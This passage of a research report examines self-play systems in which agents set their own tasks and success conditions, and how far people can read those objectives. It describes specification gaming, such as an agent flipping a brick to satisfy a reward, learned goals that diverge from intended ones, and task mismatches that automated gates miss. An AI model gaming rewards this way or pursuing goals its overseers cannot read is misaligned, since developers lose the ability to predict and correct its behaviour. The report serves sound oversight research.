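# Agents that set their own objectives in forms humans cannot read: risks and open questions for self-play and automated task creation

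## Self-set objectives and what it means to read one

A self-set objective is a task, together with its success condition, that a trained system produces for itself or for a copy of itself. The success condition is the rule, program, measurement or model that determines whether an attempt at the task earns a reward. Researchers first built such systems around 2017 for navigation and control problems, and have since extended the method to language models that write their own programming and mathematics problems. The objectives can be English sentences, computer programs, saved states of a simulated world, images, or lists of numbers whose meaning the system learned during training. People can read some of these forms much better than others. When nobody can read an objective, it is hard to predict what behaviour the training will encourage.

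### Reinforcement learning and the self-play loop

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent observes its environment, acts, and receives a number called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, the function that picks its actions, so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) note in their survey, *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, that the agent traditionally receives rewards only for what it has tried and has no access to the function that computes them.

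Developers usually have a language model make several attempts at each problem. A verifier (a program or model that checks answers, such as a code interpreter or proof checker) marks each attempt right or wrong, and the algorithm reinforces attempts that did better than the group's average. If every attempt gets the same mark, none beats the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability of this as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the model's chance of solving the task and G is the number of attempts. With eight attempts, the probability is under 1% for a task the model solves half the time, and about 92% for a task it solves 1% or 99% of the time.

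This is a large part of why developers want tasks that change with the model. A fixed set of problems gets easier as training goes on, until every answer in most groups is correct. Writing new problems by hand is slow. Liu and colleagues cite five months of human effort to generate the data for AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps used to test agents. The supply is also small. *GASP* (2026), a study of self-play for coding models, had 601 questions in its training split. A fixed set also covers only what its creators thought to include. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that training on such a set therefore cannot reveal weaknesses in domains missing from it.

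In asymmetric self-play, a proposer invents tasks for a solver to attempt, replacing the fixed set of tasks. One model often plays both roles. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) traces the method to work on agents that set goals for one another in navigation and control, and before that to programs that played board games against themselves. Explorer-Zero, which Liu and colleagues built for language-model agents, uses this method.

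1. The proposer makes a task. It explores the environment, declares what it intends to do, does it, and submits a description in English. The software saves the state that the environment has reached at that point, along with any intermediate states the proposer chose to mark as subtasks.
2. A gate filters the proposals. It keeps a task only if the proposer properly submitted a description, no two subtasks are redundant, and every object or application named in the description also appears in the proposer's own run.
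3. The solver attempts the task several times from the same starting state. It sees the description and the environment's interface, but none of the saved states.
4. A program checks each attempt by comparing the changes the solver made with the changes the proposer made. A match at the end earns 1. A failed attempt earns the fraction of marked subtasks it completed.
5. The algorithm updates both roles, in alternating phases, with one role frozen while the other trains. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeded.

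Other systems use the same loop with different parts. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) formalises a setting in which the proposer writes a program and an input, and running the program produces the correct answer, so the proposer never has to state it.

Rewarding the proposer only when the solver fails pushes it towards impossible tasks, as Yang and colleagues point out, and rewarding it only when the solver succeeds yields trivial ones. Most designs therefore use a learnability reward, which favours tasks the solver can solve sometimes but not always. The formulas differ in which difficulty they reward most. Explorer-Zero's reward peaks when the solver succeeds half the time, as does the simpler p(1 − p) in the survey by Yang and colleagues, where p is the solver's success rate. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes another common choice, 1 − p for any task that the solver solves at least once and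 fails at least once, which is highest for tasks that are barely solvable.

| Proposer's reward (p = share of attempts solved) | 1 of 8 solved | 4 of 8 solved | 7 of 8 solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minus the absolute value of 2p − 1 (Liu and colleagues) | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| p(1 − p) (Yang and colleagues) | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 1 − p (*CompassPlay*) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

Agents can improve by training on tasks they make themselves, within limits. On AppWorld, Liu and colleagues used self-play alone to raise a 30-billion-parameter model from 25% of test tasks completed to about 60%, compared with 63% for the same model trained on the full human-written set. Self-play followed by the human tasks reached 69%. The gap was wider in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator, where a smaller model reached 85% with self-play and 96% with human tasks. On this evidence, developers have good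 reason to add self-made tasks to human ones, but less reason to drop the human ones.

### Four things a person might want to read

Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair consisting of an encoding that the agent receives and a function that measures progress towards the goal. These correspond to the task statement and the success condition. Self-play also involves the proposer's reward, which shapes which tasks are proposed. The learned goal, meaning what the agent pursues after training, can differ from the objective it trained on.

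For a simulated robot arm at a table with a red block and a blue block, the task statement might be the sentence "put the red block on the blue block". The success condition might be a short program that reads the blocks' positions from the simulator. The proposer's reward might be p(1 − p), where p is the solver's success rate on this task. The learned goal might be to get the red block off the table by any means, if doing so nearly always coincided with success during training.

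Any one of these can be readable while the rest are not. The task might be a sentence in plain English, while one neural network judges the attempts and another scores the proposer. Or the solver might receive its task as a string of learned numbers, while a few lines of code that any programmer can follow determine whether it succeeded.

The proposer's reward is usually the easiest to read, but someone who knows the formula can predict only how hard the tasks will be, not what they will be about. If the reward is p(1 − p), where p is the solver's success rate, the proposer gets the same reward for "stack the blocks" as for "throw the blocks off the table", provided the solver succeeds at each half the time.

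An agent trained on unreadable vectors could still learn a goal that any observer could describe from its behavior, such as pushing every red object to the left. That description would be reliable only for situations someone had tested.

### A working definition, and one task in four forms

The papers on self-play do not share a definition of a readable objective, so this report uses its own. It calls an objective legible if an informed person can predict from it which outcomes will earn reward. An informed person knows the environment and the notation but has not watched the training. Legibility is a matter of degree, and researchers can measure it by showing people an objective and a set of outcomes and counting how many outcomes they predict correctly. The set should include outcomes that the objective's author never considered, because ordinary cases are easy to predict from an objective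 in almost any form.

In the block task, suppose the author did not foresee that the arm might hold the red block three millimetres above the blue one until time runs out.

Any English speaker can predict how "put the red block on the blue block" applies in ordinary cases. A red block resting on the blue one should earn the reward, and a red block lying on the table should not. Most readers would also say that the red block doesn't count while it is still being held, since nobody has put it anywhere yet. But these predictions are only as accurate as the match between the reader's understanding and the system's test for success. In some of the systems that Colas and colleagues survey, that test is a classifier trained to decide whether a state satisfies a sentence. Its output for the held block would depend on its training examples, which readers can't learn from the sentence. Sentences also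 leave out conditions. When DeepMind (2021) set a real robot arm the task of stacking a red object on a blue one, it added a 20-second limit and a green object to get in the way. A reader who had only the sentence would wrongly expect a reward for a stack finished after the limit.

As a program, the same task might look like this, with positions in metres, measured at the blocks' centres, and blocks four centimetres tall:

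```
def success(red, blue):
    over_blue = abs(red.x - blue.x) < 0.01 and abs(red.y - blue.y) < 0.01
    right_height = abs(red.z - blue.z - 0.04) < 0.005
    return over_blue and right_height
```

Fewer people can read the program, but those who can will see that it rewards the arm even while the arm is still holding the block. The gap of three millimetres is within the tolerance of five, and no line mentions the gripper. The same readers can work out that an upside-down red block counts and that the blue block need not be on the table. But the program does not record what its author wanted, so someone who had never seen the sentence could not tell whether rewarding the held block was a mistake.

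When a goal is given as an image, a person can see what the image shows but not how closely the agent must match it. In *Acquiring Target Stacking Skills by Goal-Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the agent received a picture of a block structure and the number of blocks, and had to reproduce the structure. In the usual approach, as Colas and colleagues describe it, a trained network turns both the target image and the current view into features, and the agent earns a reward when the distance between the two falls below a threshold. The picture shows neither the features nor the threshold, so the reader has to guess which differences matter. A gap of three millimetres may be too small for the camera to resolve, while the arm, still in view, might prevent a match. The reader would also have to guess whether a correct stack at the other end of the table would count.

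Finally, the goal may be a vector of 16 numbers, beginning 0.31, −1.20, 0.07. If an engineer had specified that the first three numbers give the red block's position and the next three the blue block's, the vector would be about as legible as the program. Latent goals are harder to read because the system learned their meaning in training and no person assigned it. An informed reader cannot predict even the ordinary case, that a finished stack is rewarded. If the vector came from a model that can also generate images, a researcher can partly remedy this by decoding it into a picture, which has all the uncertainties of a target image plus any errors the decoder makes. The researcher can also run the reward function on a list of states, including the held block, and note which ones score, but this gives no answer for a state nobody thought to list. Robot experiments have used both object arrangements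 and learned vectors as goals, so this difference arises in practice.

### Readable, read, and true to the reward

A readable objective helps only if someone reads it. Explorer-Zero's tasks are in English, and a patient person could also inspect the saved states, which record what changed in the environment. Whether anyone does so depends on how the laboratory works, because the loop runs on the gate's three mechanical rules and does not require a human reader. Developers turn to self-play to take people out of task-writing, so requiring someone to read every task would give back some of the labor saved. Reading a sample takes less work but will miss rare cases.

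The text people read may also not match what earns the reward. Explorer-Zero has small, harmless examples of this. In ALFWorld, its checker ignores which of several identical objects the solver used, so a task that names one particular apple also rewards using another. The solver can also earn partial reward for reaching checkpoints that the final description need not mention. The published rules allow a more troublesome mismatch, though Liu and colleagues do not report one. The proposer could mark one item on a to-do list as complete, delete a second item, and describe only the first change. Because the deletion would be part of the saved state, a solver that did exactly what the description says would fail the check. The gate would still let the task through, because it compares names and not meanings.

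The mismatch can also arise when people set the objective. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to stack one Lego brick on another. Their basic success condition was that the bricks be stacked, and they also experimented with shaping rewards, which are smaller rewards for progress along the way. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes how the agent, rewarded for the height of the red brick's underside, flipped the brick over instead of stacking it, which left the underside facing up. According to the paper, a fuller condition would have required the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face and the bottom face to be aligned with the top of the blue brick.

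A reply beneath the LessWrong copy of *Specification gaming* corrected its account of the reward. The agent had received a fixed reward for grasping the brick once its underside was more than three centimetres up, with nothing extra for greater height. If the reward had risen with height, a reader would expect a capable agent to lift the flipped brick as high as it could, but with a fixed threshold the flip alone is enough. So a widely read description of a reward, written by specialists for the public, was legible but slightly wrong.

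The flipped brick also shows the limit of legibility. The rule about the underside was easy to read, and an engineer would have said at once that an upside-down brick satisfied it, but nobody asked. A legible objective lets people judge correctly whether an outcome would satisfy it, but only if they think to consider that outcome.

### Autotelic and open-ended agents

Much of the vocabulary for agents that set their own goals comes from developmental robotics, a field that models machine learning on how children learn. Colas and colleagues proposed the adjective "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "end", for agents that generate and pursue their own goals and learn from their own signals of success. They apply it to any agent that selects its goals, even from a list that engineers wrote. Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned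 Agents*, use a stricter definition, under which the agent must generate its goals entirely internally. Whether a self-play system such as Absolute Zero, a language model that writes its own coding tasks, meets this definition depends on whether the proposer counts as part of the agent. If it does, the goals are internal, although people still wrote the proposer's reward and the rules of the gate.

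Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues call a process open-ended relative to an observer if, however long it has run, it will later produce something that the observer considers new. An autotelic agent isn't necessarily open-ended, since it might choose from the same few goals forever. An agent can also be open-ended while taking all its goals from outside, if the source keeps supplying new ones.

The observer in this definition may be a person or an algorithm that measures novelty, and the choice matters when goals are unreadable. An algorithm can detect that one vector of 16 numbers lies far from all earlier ones, but a person looking at the same vectors could not tell whether the agent had moved on from stacking blocks to sorting them or had found another way to encode the same stack. Colas and colleagues treat some of this unpredictability as a strength. They write that the space of possible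 behaviours may grow beyond what the experimenter can track, and they call this "perhaps the most interesting feature of such agents".

Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) were more wary in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*. They thought an agent that decided everything for itself, with no regard for people's needs, would be useless and perhaps dangerous. They proposed agents that choose their own goals but remain teachable, so that a person can influence how the agent represents goals or which ones it picks. They argued that such agents should learn representations that also make sense to their human partners. A tutor who wants to steer the arm away from throwing blocks has to be able to tell which of its goals involve throwing.

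## Goals set as object arrangements and as vectors

One agent can set a task for another without language by changing something in the world and leaving the result as the target. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, trained two policies this way. The proposer, Alice, acts for a while and then stops. The solver, Bob, has to repeat what Alice did from the same starting point or, in some environments, undo it. The method therefore needs an environment that software can reset, or one where actions are nearly reversible. Each goal is a state of the world, and in the repeat version it has at least one solution because Alice has just reached it.

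### Why Alice's reward favours tasks just beyond Bob

Both rewards depend on time:

- Bob's reward: R_B = −γ × t_B
- Alice's reward: R_A = γ × max(0, t_B − t_A)

Here t_A is the number of steps Alice takes before stopping, t_B is the number Bob takes to finish, and γ is a constant that keeps these rewards on the same scale as those of the agent's eventual task. If Bob runs out of time, t_B is the full episode length minus t_A.

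One test environment was a grid maze with a light switch, a key switch and a door. Episodes lasted up to 80 steps, and γ was 0.1. Suppose Alice opens the door and stops after 10 steps, and Bob needs 25 steps to do the same. Alice earns 0.1 × (25 − 10) = 1.5 and Bob earns −2.5. The other rows below use the same formulas.

| What happens | t_A | t_B | Alice's reward | Bob's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
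| Bob is slower than Alice | 10 | 25 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| Bob has learned the task | 10 | 10 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Bob fails a short task | 10 | 70 | 6.0 | −7.0 |
| Bob fails a long task | 30 | 50 | 2.0 | −5.0 |

Alice gets no reward for a task once Bob completes it as fast as Alice does. Among the tasks Bob fails, the short one gives Alice three times the reward of the long one, and a task that takes Alice 40 steps or more gives none. Alice's best policy is therefore to find the simplest task that Bob cannot yet complete. Bob can usually learn such a task with a little more training, and Alice then has to find a slightly harder one.

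In the maze runs, Alice at first touched no objects, then set tasks involving one, and later two and three. When Sukhbaatar and colleagues replaced Alice with a random policy, that policy never used more than one object, and Bob learned the final task much more slowly.

They also give a short proof for an idealised world with finitely many states, actions with predictable effects, and policies stored as lookup tables. Suppose neither policy can improve while the other stays fixed. Then Alice must earn zero, since any positive reward would mean that Bob was slower than Alice at some task and could improve. If Bob were slower than necessary between two states that Alice never used, Alice could earn more by using that pair. So Bob must take the fastest route between every two states.

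Neural networks trained in small steps have no such guarantee. Alice's reward favours the single hardest task over a wide range of hard ones. In an experiment with a simulated swimming worm, Alice settled on a preferred direction, so Bob mostly learned to swim that way. The researchers could see the problem by plotting where Alice handed over control, because each goal was a position in a two-dimensional pool. The worm still started earning rewards on its real task, eating green apples and avoiding red bombs, sooner than with two other exploration methods. Its final score was about the same as that of the better method.

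### OpenAI's robot arm

In 2017 self-play only supplemented training on a task that people had chosen. In *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (2021), Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues at OpenAI removed the human-chosen tasks from training. They used a simulated robot arm at a table with one or two blocks, and later with up to ten varied objects. One agent, Alice, moves the objects for a fixed number of steps (100 in the block experiments), and their final positions and rotations become the goal. A second agent, Bob, starts from the original layout and has to reproduce Alice's arrangement. An episode contains up to five goals, each starting from where the last one ended.

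A program rejects a goal if nothing has moved or if an object has fallen off the table. It also penalises goals with objects outside the placement area, the region the gripper can reach and the camera can see.

| Alice's goal | Bob's attempt | Alice's reward | Bob's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | None | 0 | None |
| Valid, but partly outside the placement area | Fails | 1 − 3 + 5 = 3 | Per-object reward only |
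| Valid, but partly outside the placement area | Succeeds | 1 − 3 = −2 | 5 + per-object reward |
| Valid | Fails | 1 + 5 = 6 | Per-object reward only |
| Valid | Succeeds | 1 | 5 + per-object reward |

Under the per-object reward, Bob earns 1 point when an object reaches its place and loses that point if the object leaves. The penalty discourages out-of-reach goals but doesn't rule them out, because Alice still earns 3 points when Bob fails one, compared with 1 point when he solves an ordinary goal.

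If Bob solves a valid goal with probability p, Alice's expected reward is 6 − 5p. This reward is highest when Bob never succeeds, whereas learnability rewards peak at a success rate of one half. The goals don't become hopelessly hard because Alice has the same arm as Bob and a limited number of steps, and Alice's own actions are a worked solution to each goal.

Bob learns from that solution through behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to imitate recorded actions. When Bob fails, the software relabels the recording of Alice's turn as a demonstration of how to reach the goal. It skips the goals Bob solved, since Alice may have reached them by a roundabout route that Bob has no reason to copy. The team also limited how far each demonstration could shift Bob's policy, because large shifts sometimes destabilised training. To keep training stable, a fifth of games matched each policy against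 an older version of its opponent. Without behavioural cloning, Bob failed every held-out block task.

The held-out tasks were arrangements that people had designed and kept out of training. The block tasks tested pushing, flipping, lifting and stacking, and Bob learned to do all four. The team also trained policies directly on a mixture of these tasks, and those did worse. Without a curriculum, the policy made no progress, and even with every hand-designed curriculum combined, it never learned to lift or stack. Plappert and colleagues report spending considerable time trying to improve these baselines.

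With varied objects, Bob could set a table, place chess pieces beside a board and solve other puzzles made of objects it had never encountered, though its success rate differed widely between tasks. It still had difficulty trapping rolling balls between cylinders, assembling a wooden rainbow and stacking more than three blocks in a set order. Everything ran in simulation, where the software can restore the table exactly for Bob's turn.

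### What an arrangement shows and leaves out

People can learn a lot from a target arrangement. In the larger experiments, Bob received a camera image of it, and anyone looking at the same image would expect a reward when the plate, knife and forks match the picture. People could sometimes recognise even unplanned goals at a glance. For example, Alice lifted several blocks at once, and she built a tower and kept it balanced with a joint of the arm.

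The image does not show the OpenAI program's matching rule, which requires each object's centre to be within 4 centimetres of its target and its rotation to be within 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. The arm's position does not count, and Bob's turn ends as soon as every object matches, so holding a red block just above a blue one earns the full reward. The pushing task treated a block's six faces as interchangeable, while the flipping task put a different letter on each face and required every letter to be in the right place.

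Sukhbaatar and colleagues used a different rule in almost every environment to decide whether Bob had succeeded. For the worm, only its location mattered, so Bob could finish in any posture. In the strategy game StarCraft, Bob had to end with at least as many minerals and units of each type as Alice. In the maze, Bob could ignore anything he couldn't see because the light was off. Someone who saw only the final states would misjudge many of these cases, but each rule takes only a line or two of code.

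It is harder to tell why Alice set a particular goal. Alice gets the same reward for a heap that happens to be hard to copy as for a neat tower, and may also have reached the arrangement by accident, with no purpose. A person can tell from one target what would satisfy it, but needs to see many targets to learn what kind of task Alice favours, as with the worm's preferred direction.

### When the target becomes a code

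A later version of Alice and Bob used latent goals, which are sets of numbers that acquire their meaning during training. Sukhbaatar, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Goal Embeddings via Self-Play for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, inserted an encoder between the target state and Bob's policy. The encoder compressed each target to three numbers in a maze and two for a simulated four-legged robot called the Ant. During self-play, each code still represented a state that Alice had reached, and the test for success was readable. The Ant had to come within a distance of 0.25 of Alice's final location.

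After self-play, the researchers removed Alice and added a third policy, Charlie. Charlie sees the real task and gives Bob a pair of numbers as a subgoal every 50 steps. Charlie does not derive these numbers from a target state, and no program checks whether Bob has achieved the subgoal. Charlie and Bob learn only from the reward for the whole task, which is 1 for each green object the Ant touches and −1 for each red one. They reached an average reward of 0.5, while three other training methods never achieved a positive average. A person reading a subgoal would see something like (0.8, −1.3) and could not look up a target state or success condition for it.

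The setter-solver method places its code at an earlier stage, where it does less to hide the goal. Racanière, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Curricula Through Setter-Solver Interactions*, trained a network called the setter to turn random numbers into goals. The setter receives a random vector z and a desired success rate f between 0 and 1. It outputs a goal for the solver, and a separate network, the judge, predicts how likely the solver is to achieve it. Three losses (quantities that training reduces) shape the setter:

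- Validity makes the setter more likely to produce goals that the solver has achieved at some point, whatever the solver's task was at the time.
- Feasibility penalises the gap between f and the judge's prediction. Both are first converted to log-odds, so if f is 0.75 and the judge predicts 0.5, the penalty is (0 − 1.10)², or about 1.2.
- Coverage rewards variety, so that the setter does not return to the same few goals.

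In one experiment the goals were colours. The solver moved around a simulated room and earned a reward when the average colour of the patch at the centre of its view was close to the goal. If the goal was green and nothing in the room was green, the solver could carry a yellow object to a blue one and look at the boundary between them. A person can see the colour the setter outputs and read the intended difficulty from f. Because z is unreadable, the only thing they cannot tell is why the setter chose green over orange.

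All three losses were necessary when the solver had to find pairs of colours, but various subsets were enough for single colours. Training was less stable when the setter could not observe the room. In a grid world where the possible goals changed every episode, the solver's performance tended to peak and then decline if the setter could not observe the grid. When the setter could observe it, performance was steadier and came close to the level reached by training on the true distribution of possible tasks.

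### Fifty skills without names

*Diversity is All You Need*, or DIAYN, leaves people even less to read at the outset. In this method from Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, the agent's goal is a label z, such as "skill 17", which has no meaning when training begins. The software draws a label at random at the start of each episode, and the policy acts on that label throughout. A second network, the discriminator, looks at each state the agent visits and guesses which label is in force. The agent's reward is

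r = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

where q(z|s) is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the correct label in state s, and p(z) is the probability of drawing that label in the first place. Logarithms are natural.

With 50 equally likely skills, p(z) is 0.02 and log p(z) is −3.91. If the discriminator gives the correct skill a probability of 0.8, log q(z|s) is −0.22, and the reward is −0.22 + 3.91, or about 3.7. The reward is 0 if the discriminator is only guessing and 3.91 if it is certain of the correct skill, so most of the available reward comes from making a skill roughly recognisable, and very little from making it completely so. The training algorithm adds a bonus for acting as randomly as possible, which pushes the skills apart because a skill with erratic movements stays recognisable only if it keeps to states that other skills seldom visit.

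As with a proposer's reward, knowing the formula hardly helps to predict behaviour. Running and falling on one's face receive the same reward if the discriminator can tell which skill the agent is using. Eysenbach and colleagues solve exactly a case with two skills on a square grid. Leaving aside the bonus for randomness, the agent does best when each skill keeps to its own half of the grid. Top and bottom halves score exactly as well as left and right halves, so solving the mathematics does not reveal which split will emerge or which skill label will go with which half.

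The simulated robots learned a wide range of behaviours. A two-legged runner called the half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop and dive. The Ant learned to jump and to walk in many kinds of curve, though never in a straight line. People named these skills after watching the robots perform them.

Training was also fairly steady, and changing the random seed made little difference to the range of skills. The researchers credit the cooperative design, in which the agent and the discriminator both do better when skills are easy to tell apart, whereas Alice is rewarded when Bob struggles. Fixing the probabilities of the labels also helped keep the skills varied. When the system learned them instead, it mostly used a few skills that were already distinctive, and the effective number of skills fell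 by about a factor of ten.

DIAYN gives the engineer limited control over which skills the agent learns. The engineer can restrict the discriminator's input, for example to the Ant's centre of mass, so that the agent earns reward only for moving its centre of mass in recognisable ways. A reader still cannot tell in advance what skill 17 will be, but can predict that it will concern where the body goes, and that waving one leg in place, however distinctively, will earn little reward.

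### Success conditions and learning rules held in networks

The discriminator is a trained network that supplies the reward, but a person chose the formula around it and what it was to measure. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, handed over the reward function as a whole. They began with an extrinsic reward, the one that defines the task people care about, and trained a network to produce a different, intrinsic reward for the agent to learn from. The procedure has two levels:

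1. A new agent with random settings starts a "lifetime" of many episodes. It adjusts its policy to earn more intrinsic reward and never learns directly from the extrinsic one.
2. The training algorithm works out how a small change in the reward network would have changed the agent's learning, and through it the total extrinsic reward over the lifetime. It adjusts the network to raise that total.
3. A fresh agent begins again with the improved reward network. Only the reward passes from one lifetime to the next.

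In one test, an agent had 200 episodes to learn to reach an invisible goal that stayed in the same place throughout. A useful reward should encourage the agent to visit new places until it finds the goal, and then to return to it. This requires memory, so the reward network receives the agent's whole history, including earlier episodes. As a result, the agent can get a reward for visiting a square in the third episode but none for visiting the same square in the thirtieth. Predicting the reward therefore requires knowing both that history and how the network uses it.

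Zheng and colleagues report that such rewards carried over to new kinds of agents and to environments where actions had different effects, while copied policies did not carry over well. They explain this by saying that a reward captures "what" an agent should strive to do, and a policy captures "how". A learned reward can thus remain in use after the agent it was trained with is gone. If nobody has understood the reward, people who reuse it will also be reinforcing any other behavior it encourages, without knowing what that behavior is.

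Other researchers have automated the design of the agent's learning rule. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) found that a rule learned entirely on toy environments also worked to some extent on Atari video games. DiscoRL, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025, extends this to large populations of agents. A "meta-network" replaces the equations that normally determine how an agent updates its policy (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025, *disco rl*). Agents also make extra predictions that have no assigned meaning, and the meta-network determines what these come to represent. One version learned from 57 Atari games and transferred to environments it had not trained on, and a second version, trained on more varied environments, was stronger.

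DiscoRL replaces another part of training that people could once read, the update rule, with a neural network. It does not choose its own objective, since the games still supply the reward. An engineer can inspect a conventional update rule line by line and work out which behaviour it will strengthen. Google DeepMind has publicly released the weights of DiscoRL's network, but an engineer cannot read them in the same way.

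### Attempts to read a reward network

In a small environment, a researcher can compute the reward in every state and draw it as a map. Zheng and colleagues chose grid worlds so that they could examine the learned rewards, and they found rewards that encouraged visits to uncertain places and adjusted before the environment changed. But each map applies to only one history, and the number of possible histories grows very quickly with the length of an agent's lifetime.

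Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, examined learned rewards with saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect a network's output. They found that the rewards often relied on incidental features of the training environment, and such a reward can fail when those features change. They also found that the methods often highlighted changes in reward that made no difference to behaviour, and concluded that reading a reward may require different tools from reading a policy.

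Jenner and Gleave (2022) addressed that problem in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*. Many different reward functions lead to the same best behaviour. For example, adding a bonus for entering a region leaves the best behaviour unchanged if the agent loses an equal amount on leaving. Their method searches for a simpler reward function equivalent to the original and displays that instead. The simplified rewards were often much easier to understand. Both studies were motivated by rewards learned from human feedback, where the reader at least knows what people wanted the network to capture. When an agent sets its own success condition, the reader may have no such intention to compare it with.

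Oh and colleagues compared DiscoRL's unnamed predictions with quantities that researchers already understand. They found that the predictions carried information about upcoming large rewards and about how random the agent's future actions would be. This partly explains what the network tracks, but such a comparison can only identify quantities that someone thought to include. It also does not give a rule for calculating how the agent will change after a particular experience.

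DIAYN's discriminator offers a more direct check because it can estimate which skill label would most likely produce a recorded behaviour. Eysenbach and colleagues used this to imitate demonstrations, which worked for standing, flipping and face-planting but not for a handstand. Across 600 tests, higher discriminator scores correlated with closer imitations. They suggest that a user in a safety-critical setting could decline tasks with a low score. The score is available only for behaviour that someone has already recorded.

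### The case for letting agents make their own subgoals

Supporters of learned goals argue that people are poorly placed to write the goals, not that unreadability is a benefit in itself. Sukhbaatar, Denton and colleagues say a good space of subgoals should cover the environment, leave out irrelevant detail, and be manageable for the agent. Self-play can meet these needs automatically, since a goal code trained on changes the agent can cause does not need to record a fixed background or random noise. Eysenbach and colleagues add that in an unfamiliar environment it is hard even to say which tasks an agent should be able to learn. Zheng and colleagues note that handwritten rewards do not account for how the agent learns, and that small errors in them can have serious consequences.

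Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, made the most general version of this argument in 2025 with a proposed architecture called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a policy for part of a task, together with a rule for when to stop. An OaK agent would build up its abilities in a repeating sequence:

1. It constructs new features, which are signals computed from its experience.
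2. It sets itself the subtask of reaching states where a promising feature is high.
3. It learns an option that accomplishes this.
4. It learns a model of where the option leads and how much reward it collects on the way.
5. It plans with these models, and keeps the features that prove useful.

Sutton argues that the world is far too large for any agent or designer to represent in advance, so an agent must form its concepts while it is running, from what it encounters, and concepts supplied by people will eventually hold it back. He presented OaK as a research vision, with some components still unsolved, such as neural networks that can keep learning indefinitely. In the form of subtask that Sutton and his collaborators favour, the agent continues to collect the main reward and receives a bonus for the feature's value when it stops. People could easily read that rule, and know that an option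 exists to raise feature 212, without knowing which situations make feature 212 high.

Racanière and colleagues point out that agents left to explore may not find useful goals. Teaching a self-driving car to do flips, for example, would be difficult and novel but of no particular benefit. When they added a loss that drew the setter towards pairs of twelve bright colours chosen by people, the solver learned those pairs much faster than with an unguided setter. It learned nothing when trained on the chosen pairs alone. The best result came when the setter generated the intermediate goals and people specified the final ones, which they could do because the goals were colours. With a code like Charlie's, people would first have to find out which vectors correspond to what they want.

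A supporter of learned goals can reasonably argue that nobody needs to read a vector, because anyone can run it and watch what happens. When the 2018 team plotted the codes for every state of a maze, the points formed two separate sheets, one for a locked door and one for an unlocked door, and each sheet preserved the layout of the rooms. The team also ran Bob several times on each of four fixed codes for the Ant, and the Ant went in a different direction for each code. With DIAYN, an observer can watch all 50 skills in an afternoon and name each one.

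The Ant experiment also shows how such observations can mislead. Bob never travelled further than 0.7 units in self-play, but travelled 6 units or more on average when the codes were held fixed. Sukhbaatar and colleagues rightly present this as evidence that the policy generalises to new situations. But an observer who had watched only self-play would have taken each code to mean a short trip to a nearby spot, and would have underestimated the distance by a factor of more than eight. Bob probably went further because the code in self-play represented the remaining difference from the target and shrank as Bob approached, whereas a fixed code never shrinks. To predict this, the observer would have needed to know how the code was used, as well as what it had produced so far.

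Watching also becomes impractical as codes get longer. Trying ten values for each number takes 100 runs for the Ant's two-number code and 1,000 for the three-number code in the maze. A vector of 16 numbers would take 10 quadrillion runs, so researchers can watch only a tiny sample, and they have little basis for choosing that sample if they can't read the vectors. Further training can also change what each vector does.

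## Absolute Zero: a language model that writes its own tasks

A language model can write its tasks in English or in code, so people can read them without decoding a vector. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single model both to write Python puzzles and to solve them. Their system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, used no problems or answers collected from people during this training. The "zero" refers only to this stage, since the models it started from had already learned from large amounts of human text and code.

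### One program, three tasks

Each puzzle is built from a program, an input, and the output that the program returns for that input. The solver has to supply whichever of the three is missing. Take this three-line program:

```
def f(xs):
    evens = [x for x in xs if x % 2 == 0]
    return sum(evens) * len(xs)
```

It adds up the even numbers in a list and multiplies the total by the length of the list. For the input [1, 2, 4], the even numbers add up to 6 and the list has three entries, so the output is 18.

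- Predict the output (the paper calls this deduction). The solver receives the program and [1, 2, 4], and the correct answer is 18.
- Find an input (abduction). The solver receives the program and the output 18. The proposer's own input was [1, 2, 4], but the answer [18] also earns the full reward, because 18 × 1 is 18.
- Infer the program (induction). The solver receives examples of inputs and outputs, along with a short message from the proposer, and has to write a program that fits them.

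For the third type, the proposer takes a program from an earlier task and writes ten inputs for it. The solver sees only half of the inputs with their outputs, so a program that just lists the right answers for those will fail on the rest. Suppose the solver sees that [1, 2, 4] gives 18 and [2] gives 2. A program that multiplies the sum of the even numbers by one less than the largest number would fit both. But for the hidden input [4, 1], it returns 12 where the original returns 8, so Python marks it wrong.

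### How a proposal earns its reward

Zhao and colleagues supplied one example to begin with, a program that returns its input unchanged. The model wrote a stock of further examples from it, and training then repeated this loop:

1. The model acts as proposer. For the first two task types, its prompt contains six earlier examples and a request for something different and difficult.
2. Software runs the proposed program. It accepts the task if the program returns a value without an error, uses no forbidden modules, and gives the same output on a second run.
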